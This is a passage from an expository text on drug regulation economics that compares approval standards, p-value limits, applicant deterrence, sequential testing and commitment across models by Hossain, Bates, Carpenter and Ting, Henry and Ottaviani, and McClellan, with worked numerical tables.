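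Hossain and colleagues prove that if one product is worth submitting, so is any better one. Each limit therefore has a participation threshold, the lowest quality at which a company applies. In the illustration, this threshold is about 48.2% at a limit of 0.10, exactly 50% at 0.05 and about 51.7% at 0.01.

The critical p-value is the p-value limit at which the threshold for applying equals the baseline, here 0.05. A product as good as the baseline passes with a probability equal to the limit, however many patients its maker enrols, so the maker would choose the cheapest trial. It breaks even when the limit equals the cost of that trial divided by the value of approval, or $50 million divided by $1 billion. This is still Tetenov's ratio, even though the applicant can now choose the size of its trial.

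At the critical value, nobody with a product worse than the baseline applies, so there are no false approvals to prevent. A stricter limit can only drive away or reject products that are good enough. In the illustration, tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.01 loses every 51% product and lowers the 52% product's chance of approval from 78% to 69%. Above the critical value, a looser limit brings in more good products but also some bad ones. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the best limit is never below the critical value, however much worse the regulator considers a false approval than a lost good product.

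The products lost in this example are only slightly better than what patients already have. The loss can be larger for less valuable products. If approval were worth $100 million instead of $1 billion, a company facing the 0.05 limit would apply only if its product worked in at least about 56% of patients. Hossain and colleagues see the same danger for rare-disease drugs and cheap medicines.

### Why failures among applicants can mislead

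The share of good products that fail after their makers apply can be a misleading measure of a regulator's standard, because it leaves out products whose makers never apply. Suppose 100 good products work in 51% of patients and another 100 work in 52%. Under the 0.01 limit, only the makers of the 52% products apply, and 31 of their products fail. With the 100 that were never submitted, 131 good products are lost. Under the 0.05 limit, all 200 companies apply and 112 products fail. The looser limit therefore raises the failure rate from 31% to 56% but reduces the number of good products lost from 131 to 112.

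The effect depends on how many products are only slightly better than the baseline. In simulations by Hossain and colleagues, the current treatment worked in 50% of patients, and the rate for new products varied around an average. When that average was 53%, failures among good products that applied rose as the limit became looser. At 62%, they rose and then fell, and at 67% they fell throughout.

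### Setting the threshold against drug costs and revenues

Hossain and colleagues compare their critical value with the conventional 0.05 limit for cancer drugs, cardiovascular drugs and vaccines. Companies keep most of the data private, so the inputs are rough figures from public sources. Single figures in the table are medians where Hossain and colleagues give one. The last column is a simple check that leaves out the cost of patients.

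| Drug category | Revenue if approved | Fixed cost | Cost per participant | Revenue at which the fixed cost is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | $1.5–50 billion | $648 million ($150 million to $1 billion) | About $130,000 | $13 billion |
| Cardiovascular drugs | $3.56 billion ($1–10 billion) | $141 million ($74–183 million) | About $130,000 | $2.8 billion |
| Vaccines | $6.9–36.9 billion | $886 million ($100 million to $1 billion) | $50,000 | $17.7 billion |

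They find that 0.05 is about the right limit for a product with the median revenue in each category. For a cancer drug that would earn around $5 billion, the critical value is between 0.1 and 0.2, so in their model the conventional 0.05 limit loses effective drugs without preventing any false approvals. They suggest that regulators who want companies to charge less should accept weaker evidence, because cheaper drugs bring in less revenue to pay for trials.

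The match with 0.05 is weak evidence for the model because the ranges for fixed cost and revenue are so wide. For cancer drugs, combining opposite ends of these ranges gives ratios of cost to revenue from 0.003 to 0.67. The comparison also assumes the FDA requires one test at 0.05, but the agency usually expects two successful trials, and a placebo is far less likely to pass both than to pass one.

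A more serious problem is that the fixed cost includes earlier research and development, which a company has already paid for by the time it decides whether to run its final trials. With $50 million still to spend on a drug worth $5 billion, the critical value would be 0.01 instead of about 0.13. The full cost matters only at the start of development, when the company can still avoid it but knows least about whether the drug works.

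### When applicants do not know their product's quality

Hossain and colleagues assume that the company knows exactly how good its product is. Bates and colleagues assume this too, but acknowledge that drug companies seldom know. Carpenter and Ting's count of drug projects also suggests that they don't, since companies submitted only about one in six of the drugs that reached human testing. A company that knew from the start that its drug was bad would have had little reason to pay for human trials.

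Suppose 300 of 1,000 drugs are good, and each company knows only that its drug has a 30% chance of being good. The trial again costs $10 million, and approval is worth $100 million. A good drug passes 80% of the time when the limit is 0.05. If trial results follow a normal distribution, it would pass the same trial 89% of the time at 0.10, 46% at 0.005 and 27% at 0.001.

| Limit | Company's expected profit | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved |
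|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $23.6 million | 266 | 70 |
| 0.05 | $17.5 million | 240 | 35 |
| 0.005 | $4.3 million | 139 | 4 |
| 0.001 | −$1.7 million (does not apply) | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of trial cost to reward is 0.10. At an approval limit of 0.10, a company certain that its drug was bad would gain nothing by applying, but none of these companies is certain, so they all apply. The regulator approves 70 bad drugs, where the models with fully informed applicants predict none. Here, tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.005 prevents 66 of these false approvals but loses another 127 good drugs, which may or may not be worthwhile. When the limit becomes too strict, the companies with good drugs stop applying along with the rest, because they all have the same information.

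Deterrence screens out drugs based only on what applicants already know about them. If some companies had reason to think their drugs had a 2% chance of working, a threshold of 0.05 would keep them from applying, since they would need a chance of about 7% to break even. Deterrence would not separate the good drugs from the bad ones among those whose companies still applied.

A regulator can still learn from a company's decision to apply when the company has only a private prior, as Bates and the same colleagues show in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023). In this setting, the significance level should be strictly below the trial cost divided by the profit from approval. With the same figures, a company that pays $10 million for a chance at $100 million must believe it has at least a 10% chance of approval. If such beliefs are accurate, 1,000 applications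 should lead to at least 100 approvals. At a significance level of 0.005, bad drugs can account for no more than about 5 of them, or 5% of approvals. At 0.05 they could account for half, and at 0.10 for all of them. A significance level equal to the cost ratio therefore guarantees very little, and the guarantee improves as the level falls below that ratio.

This argument fails if companies are too optimistic. Suppose they believe their drugs have a 30% chance of being good when only 10% are. They would still apply under the 0.005 limit, and the regulator would approve about 46 good drugs and 4 or 5 bad ones. Bad drugs would make up nearly 9% of approvals, above the 5% ceiling. The companies would lose money on average, which might eventually correct their optimism, but drug development takes many years and investors may be slow to learn.

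Risk aversion makes companies less likely to apply. Bates and colleagues note that a threshold that makes it unprofitable to apply with an ineffective product will still deter cautious companies with ineffective products, but it may also deter cautious companies with effective ones. This probably affects small companies most, since one failed trial can ruin them.

### Letting applicants choose their own test

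The regulator would like to give more confident applicants a looser limit, because their products are more likely to be good. But if it asked applicants how confident they were, all of them would claim to be confident.

In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) propose that the regulator offer a menu of tests, each with its own p-value limit, cost and reward. Applicants don't know whether their products work, but each has a private estimate of the odds. Suppose the regulator offers the trial from the previous example with a limit of 0.005 for $10 million, or with a limit of 0.05 for $25 million. The looser limit raises a good drug's chance of approval by about 34 percentage points and a bad drug's by 4.5 points. That increase is worth about $22 million to a company that is 60% confident its drug works, so it pays the extra $15 million.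 It is worth only about $12 million to a company that is 25% confident, so that company takes the strict test and still expects to gain $2 million. Both companies apply, and the regulator can infer from their choices how confident they are.

Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator with a suitable menu can do as well as if it knew every applicant's estimate. If the regulator controls the limits, costs and rewards, offering a menu instead of a single contract can add almost no financial cost. For drugs, however, the market sets the reward, so a menu works only over the range of limits where loosening the test helps good products more than bad ones. In one example, where the test detects good products easily, that range ends at a limit of about 0.16. They suggest the FDA could vary the cost of applying through extra trial requirements or a down payment.

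These results come from theory and invented numerical examples, and they assume that the regulator knows exactly how likely a good product is to pass each test. A surcharge could also exclude a small company that was confident but short of money. Still, a menu lets the regulator demand more from doubtful applicants without demanding more from everyone.

### Experiments that the regulator can watch

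In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm starts with better information than the regulator but is still uncertain, and it can run up to two experiments before applying. The regulator sees every result. Unlike the regulators in the other models, it cannot commit to a rule in advance, so it judges each application by whether the product's expected quality meets the regulator's minimum.

The firm's early research has made its product look either strong or weak, and only the firm knows which. Suppose the research consisted of five small trials, of which two succeeded for a strong product and one for a weak product. The regulator requires an expected success rate of at least 41%. After one successful public experiment, the strong product has three successes in six trials, or 50%, and meets the minimum. The weak product has two in six, or 33%, and needs a second success to reach three in seven,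 or 43%.

After one successful experiment, firms with good and weak products alike want to apply. If the regulator approved them all, too many of the products would be weak, so it must reject just enough applications that a firm with a weak product gains as much from running a second experiment as from applying at once. The more expensive experiments are, the less attractive a second one is, and the more applications the regulator must reject. Carpenter and Ting expect experiments to be cheaper for large firms, which have more experience. So when firms apply after only one experiment, the regulator approves more of the large firms' applications, including those for weak products, and wrongly rejects more good products from small firms.

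The pattern reverses after a failure followed by a success. A firm with a weak product had to decide after the failure whether to pay for another experiment. If experiments are expensive, few such firms continue, and the regulator can approve more applications without encouraging more of them to continue. In the illustration, applying costs 0.2, on a scale where approval is worth the product's success rate. If the cost of an experiment rises from 0.001 to 0.007, the approval rate falls from 83% to 81% after one success but rises from 72% to 85% after a failure and a success. So when testing is long, false approvals are more common among small firms' products, and wrongful rejections are more common among large firms' products.

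A higher minimum quality reduces false approvals in every case and increases wrongful rejections. No firm in the basic model abandons a product that the regulator could have approved, but Carpenter and Ting note that a firm could do so after an early failure if firms could experiment for longer.

They tested the predictions about false approvals on two sets of FDA-approved drugs. The first contained 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985. As a sign of a bad approval, they counted the lines of serious label revisions that the US General Accounting Office had recorded for each drug. They measured a firm's size by the number of drugs it had previously taken into human testing. Among larger firms' drugs with less than six years of testing, revisions increased with firm size, as predicted. But this result is based on 18 drugs, and it disappears when they extend the cut-off to eight years, which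 raises the number of drugs to 34. Among larger firms' drugs with longer testing, revisions decreased with firm size.

The second set contained 1,071 more recent drugs. Withdrawal from the market in at least one other highly developed country was treated as the sign of a bad approval, and 6.1% of the drugs had been withdrawn in this way. Among larger firms' drugs with more than ten years of testing, a typical increase in firm size was associated with a withdrawal rate about 9 percentage points lower. For drugs with shorter testing, the estimate had the predicted sign but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The reversal therefore has reasonable support for drugs with long testing but little for the rest.

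Carpenter and Ting also predict that a higher cost of applying leads to more false approvals. A firm that pays more to apply shows more confidence in its product, so the regulator approves more readily. They test this with a 1992 law that charged companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Delays had been so expensive that the law lowered the total cost of applying. Shorter approval times were associated with fewer signs of bad approvals in all four of their estimates, and two of these were statistically significant. But the evidence comes only from changes over time, so better methods of detecting dangerous drugs could also explain the result.

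Label revisions and withdrawals abroad are both indirect measures of bad approvals. Regulators may revise a label because doctors have learned more about a useful drug, and a company may withdraw a drug abroad because it sells poorly.

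## Testing in stages: how a higher standard brings earlier abandonment

In the one-shot models, a company cannot abandon testing partway through. In practice, a development programme can run for years, and the company sees the results as they come in. After each batch of patients, it can pay for more testing, apply for approval or drop the product. It may drop a good product after a run of bad early results, because the testing still needed for approval would cost more than it is worth. A stricter standard increases the amount of testing needed, which can lead the company to give up earlier.

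### One person who pays, tests and decides

In Wald's model, which Henry and Ottaviani use as their benchmark, a single decision-maker both pays for the evidence and decides on approval. Another result is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. That is unlikely when the posterior is close to zero or one, so the decision-maker stops testing there. The best plan is therefore to approve the product when the posterior rises to an upper threshold, reject it when the posterior falls to a lower one, and keep testing in between.

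In Henry and Ottaviani's version, evidence arrives continuously and research costs a constant amount per unit of time. The running total of results drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad. Random noise also moves the total in both directions, so a good product can look bad for quite a while.

To compare the cases below, suppose 250 of 1,000 products are good, so the prior is 0.25. Approval is worth 100 to the product's maker. The public gains 300 if the regulator approves a good product and loses 300 if it approves a bad one. If q is the posterior probability that a product is good, the log odds are ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.9 at 95%. Enough research to move the log odds an average of one unit towards the truth costs 20. Delay doesn't reduce the value of any payoff.

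A single decision-maker who counted both the company's interests and the public's would gain 400 from approving a good product and lose 200 from approving a bad one. They would approve when the posterior probability that the product is good reached about 0.85, and give up when it fell to about 0.06. This plan approves 205 of the 250 good products and 37 of the 750 bad ones. It loses the other 45 good products because finding them would cost more than they are worth.

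### Why the abandonment point rises

When Henry and Ottaviani split this role between an applicant and a regulator, the upper threshold becomes the approval standard and the lower one becomes the point at which the applicant stops testing and gives up.

Suppose early results have lowered the posterior to 0.15. If the product is good, the research needed to raise the posterior to 0.6 would cost 43 on average, compared with 62 for 0.8 and 94 for 0.95. The company earns 100 only if the posterior reaches the standard, and it thinks the product is probably bad. It keeps testing if the standard is 0.6 but gives up if the standard is 0.8.

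The original prior does not affect this decision once the applicant knows the current posterior. An applicant keeps testing a promising product through more bad results than a doubtful one only because its prior is further above the abandonment point.

Henry and Ottaviani call evidence before approval and evidence before abandonment "strategic substitutes" for the applicant. If the regulator requires more evidence before approval, the applicant supplies less before abandoning a product. The regulator then gets stronger evidence about the products that succeed but weaker evidence about the ones that fail.

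### Calculating the losses

When nobody minds waiting, a short formula gives the abandonment point. Let S be the approval standard, s the abandonment point and q the prior. Because the possible posteriors must average to the prior, the chance of approval is (q − s)/(S − s). A lower s raises that chance but prolongs testing of products that will fail.

The expected cost of the research depends on the function

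f(q) = (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)).

This function is zero at a belief of 0.5 and grows without limit as the belief approaches zero or one. If a is the chance of approval, the applicant expects to spend k × [a f(S) + (1 − a) f(s) − f(q)]. The constant k is the cost of moving the log odds by one unit, here 20. It grows with the square of the noise in the results, so doubling the noise quadruples the cost of research.

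The applicant chooses the s that gives it the largest expected profit. If v is the value of approval, that s satisfies

f(S) − f(s) − f′(s)(S − s) = v/k,

where f′(s) is the slope of f at s. The prior does not appear in the condition, which is why the abandonment point does not depend on it.

With v = 100 and k = 20, the right-hand side is 5. The table shows the results for the 1,000 products. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real market.

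| Approval standard | Abandonment point | Good products lost (of 250) | Bad products approved (of 750) | Average research spending per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 8 (3%) | 564 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 70 (28%) | 120 | 14.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 139 (56%) | 28 | 10.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 250 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Spending on research rises with the standard until about 0.6, then falls. From about 0.93 upwards, no company starts testing, because the abandonment point is above the prior. But good products are also lost at much lower standards. Raising the standard from 0.6 to 0.8 prevents 92 false approvals and loses another 69 good products, all from companies that began testing.

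In the one-shot model with a fixed cost, no good product was lost until the standard was high enough that applicants stopped testing, because applicants could choose a test that every good product passes. An applicant testing in stages can only collect noisy results and pays for each one, so it sometimes abandons a good product when the results so far are poor.

The losses depend heavily on what approval is worth. If it were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a standard of 0.95 would bring the abandonment point down to about 0.02. Only 6% of the good products would then be lost, and the regulator would approve 12 bad ones.

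These calculations assume that the applicant knows no more about its product than the regulator does. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) drops this assumption but keeps research costs that depend on log-likelihood ratios. An applicant with better private information chooses a more informative test than it would if everyone knew what it knows, because applicants with worse information would find that test too costly to imitate. Only the applicant with the worst information does no extra testing. Private knowledge can therefore counteract the tendency of participating applicants to supply too little evidence.

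### Who can hold out for more evidence

So far the standard has simply been a number. Henry and Ottaviani ask where it comes from, and compare three arrangements.

In the first case, the applicant can ask for approval only once and the regulator has made no promise about how it will decide. The regulator then approves any product whose posterior has reached the regulator's break-even belief, which is 0.5 in the illustration. The applicant knows this, so it stops testing as soon as the posterior reaches 0.5. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, had studied a person who gains influence by deciding when to stop collecting free public evidence. Henry and Ottaviani add costs for evidence and delay. As both costs shrink to zero, the result approaches the prosecutor's best investigation in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, even though the applicant does not have to commit to a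 test design.

In the second arrangement, which Henry and Ottaviani call "no commitment", the regulator can refuse and wait, and the applicant can go back to testing. At a posterior of exactly 0.5, the regulator expects to gain nothing by approving, so it loses nothing by waiting for more evidence, which might improve its decision and which it doesn't pay for. It therefore holds out until the expected loss from delaying a probably good product outweighs the value of more information. Because the applicant foresees this, it gives up testing earlier.

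In the third arrangement, the regulator announces a standard before research begins and keeps to it. It chooses the standard that is best for it, given how the announcement will affect the applicant's abandonment point.

This table applies the three arrangements to the illustration.

| Arrangement | Approval standard | Abandonment point | Good products approved | Bad products approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
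| One request | 0.50 | 0.08 | 204 | 204 |
| No commitment | No testing begins | – | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator commits | 0.74 | 0.14 | 137 | 48 |

The illustration makes the second arrangement look worse than it usually would be. The regulator loses nothing by waiting here, so it always wants more evidence from an applicant that is still willing to supply it, and an applicant starting at 0.25 can never expect to satisfy it. A regulator that cared about delay would eventually settle for some finite amount of evidence, and more products would enter testing. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, find that such a collapse can also occur when producing evidence is costly for one side, processing it is costly for the other, and neither can commit to its future actions. When these costs are small, however, their model has many possible outcomes, ranging from the persuader's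 ideal to full disclosure.

Henry and Ottaviani match the three arrangements to periods in American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs using evidence the companies presented. It could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. A 1938 law, passed after the toxic medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, led to the second arrangement, as the FDA gradually gained the power to require further evidence. They place the third after a 1962 law that let the agency set standards for each stage of testing.

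The match is loose, at least for the third period. The FDA's diabetes guidance reached Takeda after the company had paid for its trials, so it is closer to what a regulator without commitment would do.

### Why a regulator that can commit asks for less

A regulator that can commit to a standard sets a lower one than a regulator that cannot. This may seem odd, because commitment sounds like toughness and a regulator with that power could commit to any standard.

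Henry and Ottaviani compare two effects of committing to a slightly lower standard. Without commitment, the regulator sets the standard that is best for it given when the applicant will quit, so a small reduction does it very little harm. But the same reduction makes the applicant quit later, and the regulator gains from the extra research because it pays for none of it. A slightly lower standard therefore leaves the regulator better off. It keeps reducing the standard until the growing harm from weaker evidence at approval equals the benefit from later abandonment.

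In the illustration, lowering the standard from 0.8 to 0.74 adds 26 good approvals and 20 bad ones, which is a net gain for a regulator that weighs the two equally. The applicant's expected profit per product also rises, from 3.3 to 6.1, because the applicant is more likely to succeed. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the committed standard always lies between the break-even belief and the standard without commitment, and that commitment leaves neither side worse off.

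The best committed standard also rises with the prior, from 0.74 for products that start at 0.25 to about 0.83 for products that start at 0.4. When a product is likely to be approved anyway, its maker is less likely to need a lenient standard to keep testing, and such a standard is more likely to let the product through with too little evidence. A regulator cannot get a product tested if its prior is below 0.08, because the applicant would not test it even at a standard of 0.5 and the regulator would lose by going lower.

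This dependence on the prior makes the promise hard to keep. Suppose a product starts with a prior of 0.25 under a standard of 0.74, and good results raise the posterior to 0.4. The regulator would then prefer a standard of 0.83. If applicants expect the regulator to raise the standard, they will be quicker to abandon products from the start of testing.

In the one-shot models, the regulator had the opposite temptation, to approve a product that had fallen short of the announced standard. The two results are consistent, because the one-shot applicant could not do any more testing and the regulator had no further evidence to wait for. A regulator that can get another trial at the applicant's expense is tempted to ask for it. Real regulators probably face both temptations, depending on how much money and time the applicant has left.

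Commitment can also make the best standard harsher. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2021), in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, study agents who know whether they are good or bad and can improve the evidence they are likely to produce. The decision-maker commits to a standard to discourage bad agents from doing this and encourage good ones. If the effect on bad agents matters more, the best standard is harsher than it would be without commitment when most agents are probably bad, and softer when most are probably good. If the effect on good agents matters more, the pattern reverses. Henry and Ottaviani's result therefore applies best when the main danger is that applicants give up too early, and less well when bad applicants can make their evidence look better.

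A regulator could also lower the standard during testing, when bad results bring the applicant close to quitting. Henry and Ottaviani consider only fixed standards.

### Counting the costs of both sides

A regulator that commits gets more from the applicant's research than one that considers a single request, but this does not show which arrangement is better for the two sides combined. Henry and Ottaviani add up both payoffs, including research costs, and compare the total with what Wald's single decision-maker would achieve.

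If research is free and nobody minds waiting, commitment is clearly better because the regulator demands certainty, the applicant supplies it, and the regulator makes no mistakes of either kind. Under a single request, the applicant still stops at the break-even belief, which leads to many false approvals.

Research costs can reverse this ranking. They make the applicant abandon products too early under all three arrangements, because the applicant ignores the public's share of the benefit from a good product. A higher standard makes this problem worse. Expensive research also makes it sensible to accept more false approvals, but a regulator that doesn't pay for research or earn the company's profits has no reason to do so. Henry and Ottaviani prove that when research costs are high enough, the single request gives a higher total than commitment. If delay is harmful enough, the single request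 is better however much research costs.

The illustration shows the reversal. The table gives the total value per product, counting the company and the public equally.

| Cost of moving the log odds one unit | One request | Regulator commits | Single decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 27 | 33 | 43 |
| 50 | 13 | 12 | 15 |

In the last row, the regulator lowers its committed standard to about 0.60 to keep applicants testing, but it still does slightly worse than with the single request.

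The weight this result deserves depends on whose gains count. Under the single request, the applicant supplies only break-even evidence, so the public gains nothing on average in any row of the table and the whole total is company profit. A regulator responsible only for patients would prefer commitment in every row, because commitment gives the public 75, about 27 and about 9 per product. The reversal is therefore an argument about total welfare, and people who think a drug agency should ignore company profits have little reason to accept it.

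The single request also requires the applicant not to reapply after a refusal, but companies often return with a new trial, as Disc did. To get the advantages of a single request, an agency would have to refuse to consider such new evidence, which would be hard to defend to patients.

The comparison also depends on the drug's price. A higher price encourages the company to continue testing and discourages a regulator that represents patients from approving the drug. Henry and Ottaviani find that the single request gives the higher total when the price is above a threshold, and commitment does when it is below.

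The timing of the price decision matters even more. If the company sets the price when it requests approval, it can capture the drug's full benefit to patients. Its interests then match those of Wald's decision-maker, and all three arrangements give the best possible result. But if the patients' side sets the price at that point, it can push it too low for the company to recover its research costs. The company expects this and does no research. The first case is generous to companies and rather unrealistic, since insurers negotiate most American drug prices. The second case shows that uncertainty about payment can deter testing even when the approval standard is reasonable.

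### When the regulator should discourage testing

In all these cases, the regulator wants as much research as it can get and ignores the resources that trials use, including money, doctors' time and patients who could have joined other trials. An agency that considered these resources would sometimes want less research.

A different set of products has a prior of 0.20. A good product is worth 100 to patients before they pay for it, a bad one does 100 of harm, and the company earns 100 from sales if the product is approved. The price moves money from patients to the company, so it doesn't change the total value to society. Research costs the same as before.

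At a standard of 0.75, the company has a 9.5% chance of approval and expects to spend 7.6 on research. It expects a small profit, so it starts testing. Society gains only 4.7 on average from the approvals, less than the expected research cost. No other standard would make the research worthwhile, because even Wald's decision-maker would not test a product with a prior below about 0.245. The best policy is to set the standard above about 0.87, where the company would not start testing.

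Henry and Ottaviani call this a blocking commitment. They compare it with the FDA's review of early evidence before a company may test a drug in people. In 2013 the agency received 1,410 applications to begin such tests and put 8.9% of them on hold, according to a count they cite by Lapteva and Pariser. It eventually authorised half of the held applications. The comparison is only partial, because the FDA can also stop a trial to protect participants.

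For more promising products, the result depends on the price. If the price is low, companies do too little research, and an agency that counts research costs should, as before, commit to a lower standard than it would apply without commitment. If the price is high, companies persist too long after bad results, and the agency should commit to a higher standard than it would otherwise apply so that they quit sooner. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that cancer immunotherapy might be an example. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that more than 1,000 trials were under way, so many that it was difficult to recruit enough patients.

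Earlier abandonment is therefore not always a failure of regulation. Whether a strict standard deters too much testing depends on what the abandoned research would have cost, which companies know better than regulators do, and on what it might have found, which nobody knows.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Henry and Ottaviani's predictions about abandonment are hard to check against drug records, because companies seldom publish what they believed when they gave up on a drug. In a laboratory, the experimenter can calculate when a participant should stop.

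Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey studied a related game in *Information gatekeepers* (2011). Two adversaries want opposite decisions from a third person. Either can pay for public evidence, which may help the other side, and the third person decides based on all the evidence once both have stopped collecting it. In theory, an adversary whose costs rise should collect less evidence, and its opponent should collect more.

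Participants played 40 matches and, as predicted, bought more evidence when it was cheap for them and when it was expensive for their opponent. About 15% of their decisions were mistakes according to the theory. The rate of buying too much evidence was 39%, and the rate of buying too little was 8%. These rates add up to far more than 15%, so they must refer to different situations. Presumably participants continued in 39% of the cases where they should have stopped, and stopped in 8% of the cases where they should have continued.

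The experiment supports Henry and Ottaviani's claim about earlier abandonment only indirectly. An opponent with cheap evidence made winning harder, much as a stricter standard would, and participants responded by buying less evidence. But the opponent paid for its evidence, which the regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model never does, and the experiment varied the cost of evidence rather than the amount required for approval.

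If companies, like the participants, tend to continue when they should stop, a stricter standard would lose fewer good products than the calculations above suggest, and companies would waste more money on bad ones. Participants became gradually less likely to buy evidence around the point where, in theory, they should have stopped. *Information gatekeepers* found little sign of learning over the 40 matches, so inexperience with the game probably does not explain the errors.

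Frechette (2017) presented results from a persuasion game in which senders supplied more information when the receiver was more demanding, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's model predicts. Senders revealed more than the theory predicted when they could not misreport their information, and less when they could. This supports the rising part of the relationship between standards and evidence, but provides little evidence about the falling part, which depends on the cost of producing the evidence. Degan and colleagues' game also leaves this out, since it concerns how researchers select their samples.

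Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) studied Wald's original problem. Their participants chose between two options with uncertain payoffs and could wait and pay for more information before choosing. They departed from the best strategy in systematic ways, even though they faced no regulator or opponent. Some of the mistakes in persuasion games may therefore come from difficulty knowing when to stop gathering information, rather than from misunderstanding the other side.

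Laboratory participants are usually students playing for small sums. If they test less when success becomes harder, the incentive is at least simple enough to notice without training, and companies with statisticians and financial advisers should notice it too. The size of the response may differ, however. A student who buys one result too many loses very little, while a company that runs one trial too many may lose tens of millions of dollars and have to explain the decision to its investors. Companies also have to guess at the prior, which experimenters usually announce. And a manager may continue a project because their job depends on it, an incentive that students in a laboratory don't have.

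No published experiment seems to have tested the prediction directly, by charging an applicant for each result and changing only the approval standard. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

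## Rules that relax, reward or share costs as evidence arrives

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator applies one standard throughout testing. With the figures in the illustration, if the regulator commits to a standard of 0.74, the company stops testing when the posterior falls to 0.14. Both would then be better off with a standard of 0.60, because the company would continue testing and the regulator, whose break-even belief is 0.5, would rather approve the product at 0.60 than see it dropped. But if the regulator had announced 0.60 for everyone, it would have had to approve the more promising products on weaker evidence too.

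Economists and statisticians have proposed several ways to keep a discouraged applicant testing without lowering the standard for all the others.

### A standard that falls when the applicant would quit

*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models a regulator that can commit to any rule, including one that depends on the whole history of results. As in Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company pays for the tests and can quit at any time.

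The regulator can improve on the fixed rule by lowering the standard for products whose makers are about to quit. Of the 1,000 products in the illustration, 185 reach a posterior of 0.74 and win approval. For the other 815, of which 113 are good, the posterior falls to 0.14, where their makers would quit. If the regulator then lowers the standard to 0.60 for these products only, their makers keep testing until the posterior reaches 0.60 or falls to 0.10. About 65 more products win approval, 39 of them good and 26 bad. The regulator loses nothing on the first 185, because it approved them on the same evidence as before.

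McClellan proves that the best rule makes this kind of concession gradually. The standard stays fixed until the company is about to quit. After that, each new low in the evidence lowers the standard just enough to make further testing worthwhile for the company. The standard never rises again, even if results improve. At a fixed lower limit, the regulator would lose more than it gained from further concessions, so it lets the company quit.

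The table shows how such a rule applies to one product. The standard starts at 0.74, and the other figures come from the earlier formula for the abandonment point.

| What happens | Posterior | Lowest posterior so far | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing begins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Good early results | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Poor results, and the company is about to quit | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
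| More poor results | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| A recovery | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| A new low | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| A strong recovery, and the regulator approves | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If the results had kept getting worse, the standard would have reached 0.50 when the posterior was just under 0.08. The regulator would then have stopped lowering it, since any lower standard would mean approving products more likely to be bad than good.

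Applied to all 1,000 products, this rule does much better than the best fixed standard.

| Rule | Good products approved (of 250) | Bad products approved (of 750) | Public's gain per product | Company's profit per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.50 | 204 | 204 | 0 | 27 |
| Fixed at 0.74 | 137 | 48 | 27 | 6 |
| Starts at 0.74 and can fall to 0.50 | 194 | 82 | 33 | 6 |

The falling standard saves almost as many good products as a fixed standard of 0.50, with well under half the false approvals. The total gain per product is about 40, close to the 43 that Wald's single decision-maker would achieve. (This regulator would do better still by starting above 0.74, because waiting costs it nothing in the illustration. A regulator that minds delay has a reason to begin lower.)

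The fixed standard is inferior because the company can quit partway through. McClellan shows that a fixed standard would still be best if the company could refuse only at the start.

McClellan's rule is also easier for a regulator to keep to than a fixed standard. Henry and Ottaviani's best fixed standard rises with the prior, so good early results tempt the regulator to ask for more than it promised. Good results create no such temptation under McClellan's best schedule, because the schedule doesn't depend on the prior when it is stated in terms of posterior beliefs. He finds that even a regulator that cannot commit could follow the same schedule, though he doesn't show that it would.

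### Longer testing and more false approvals

Under a fixed standard of 0.74, 26% of approved products are bad, however long testing took. Under the falling standard, that rate applies only to products approved before the first reduction. Products approved later met a lower standard, and in the illustration about 37% of them are bad. McClellan therefore predicts more false approvals among products that took a long time to win approval.

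Finding this pattern in real approvals would not prove that the regulator had relaxed its standard. McClellan notes that others have found a similar link between decision time and error when a single decision-maker, with no applicant to encourage, judges quality that can take many values instead of two. Products close to the borderline take longer to judge and are easier to misjudge.

Regulators may also relax a standard without announcing it. Suppose a regulator requires one successful trial, and a success multiplies the odds that the product is good by 8.5. If the probability that the product is good starts at 0.25, a success raises it to 0.74. If the first trial fails, the probability falls to 0.14, and the company can run a second trial with the same requirement. A success then raises the probability to only 0.58, so the standard for the product has fallen even though the requirement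 for each trial has not changed. McClellan argues that allowing a second trial on these terms is a rough version of his rule.

His other example is Alzheimer's disease. After many failed trials had discouraged companies, the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of the criteria for a successful trial. The example supports the model only weakly, because the failures involved many different drugs, and the agency may have been responding to patients or to new research on the early stages of the disease.

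### Is a falling standard too lenient?

An approval standard that falls after poor results seems unfair to the makers of better products, and it might seem to give companies a reason to welcome poor results. The product in the first table won approval at 0.60 because its early results were poor, while one with better early results would have needed 0.74.

McClellan's model addresses the second concern well. The standard falls only far enough to make the company indifferent between testing and quitting, so a company at a new low expects no profit from continuing. The company's average profit in the second table is therefore the same with and without the concessions, and the whole gain goes to the public.

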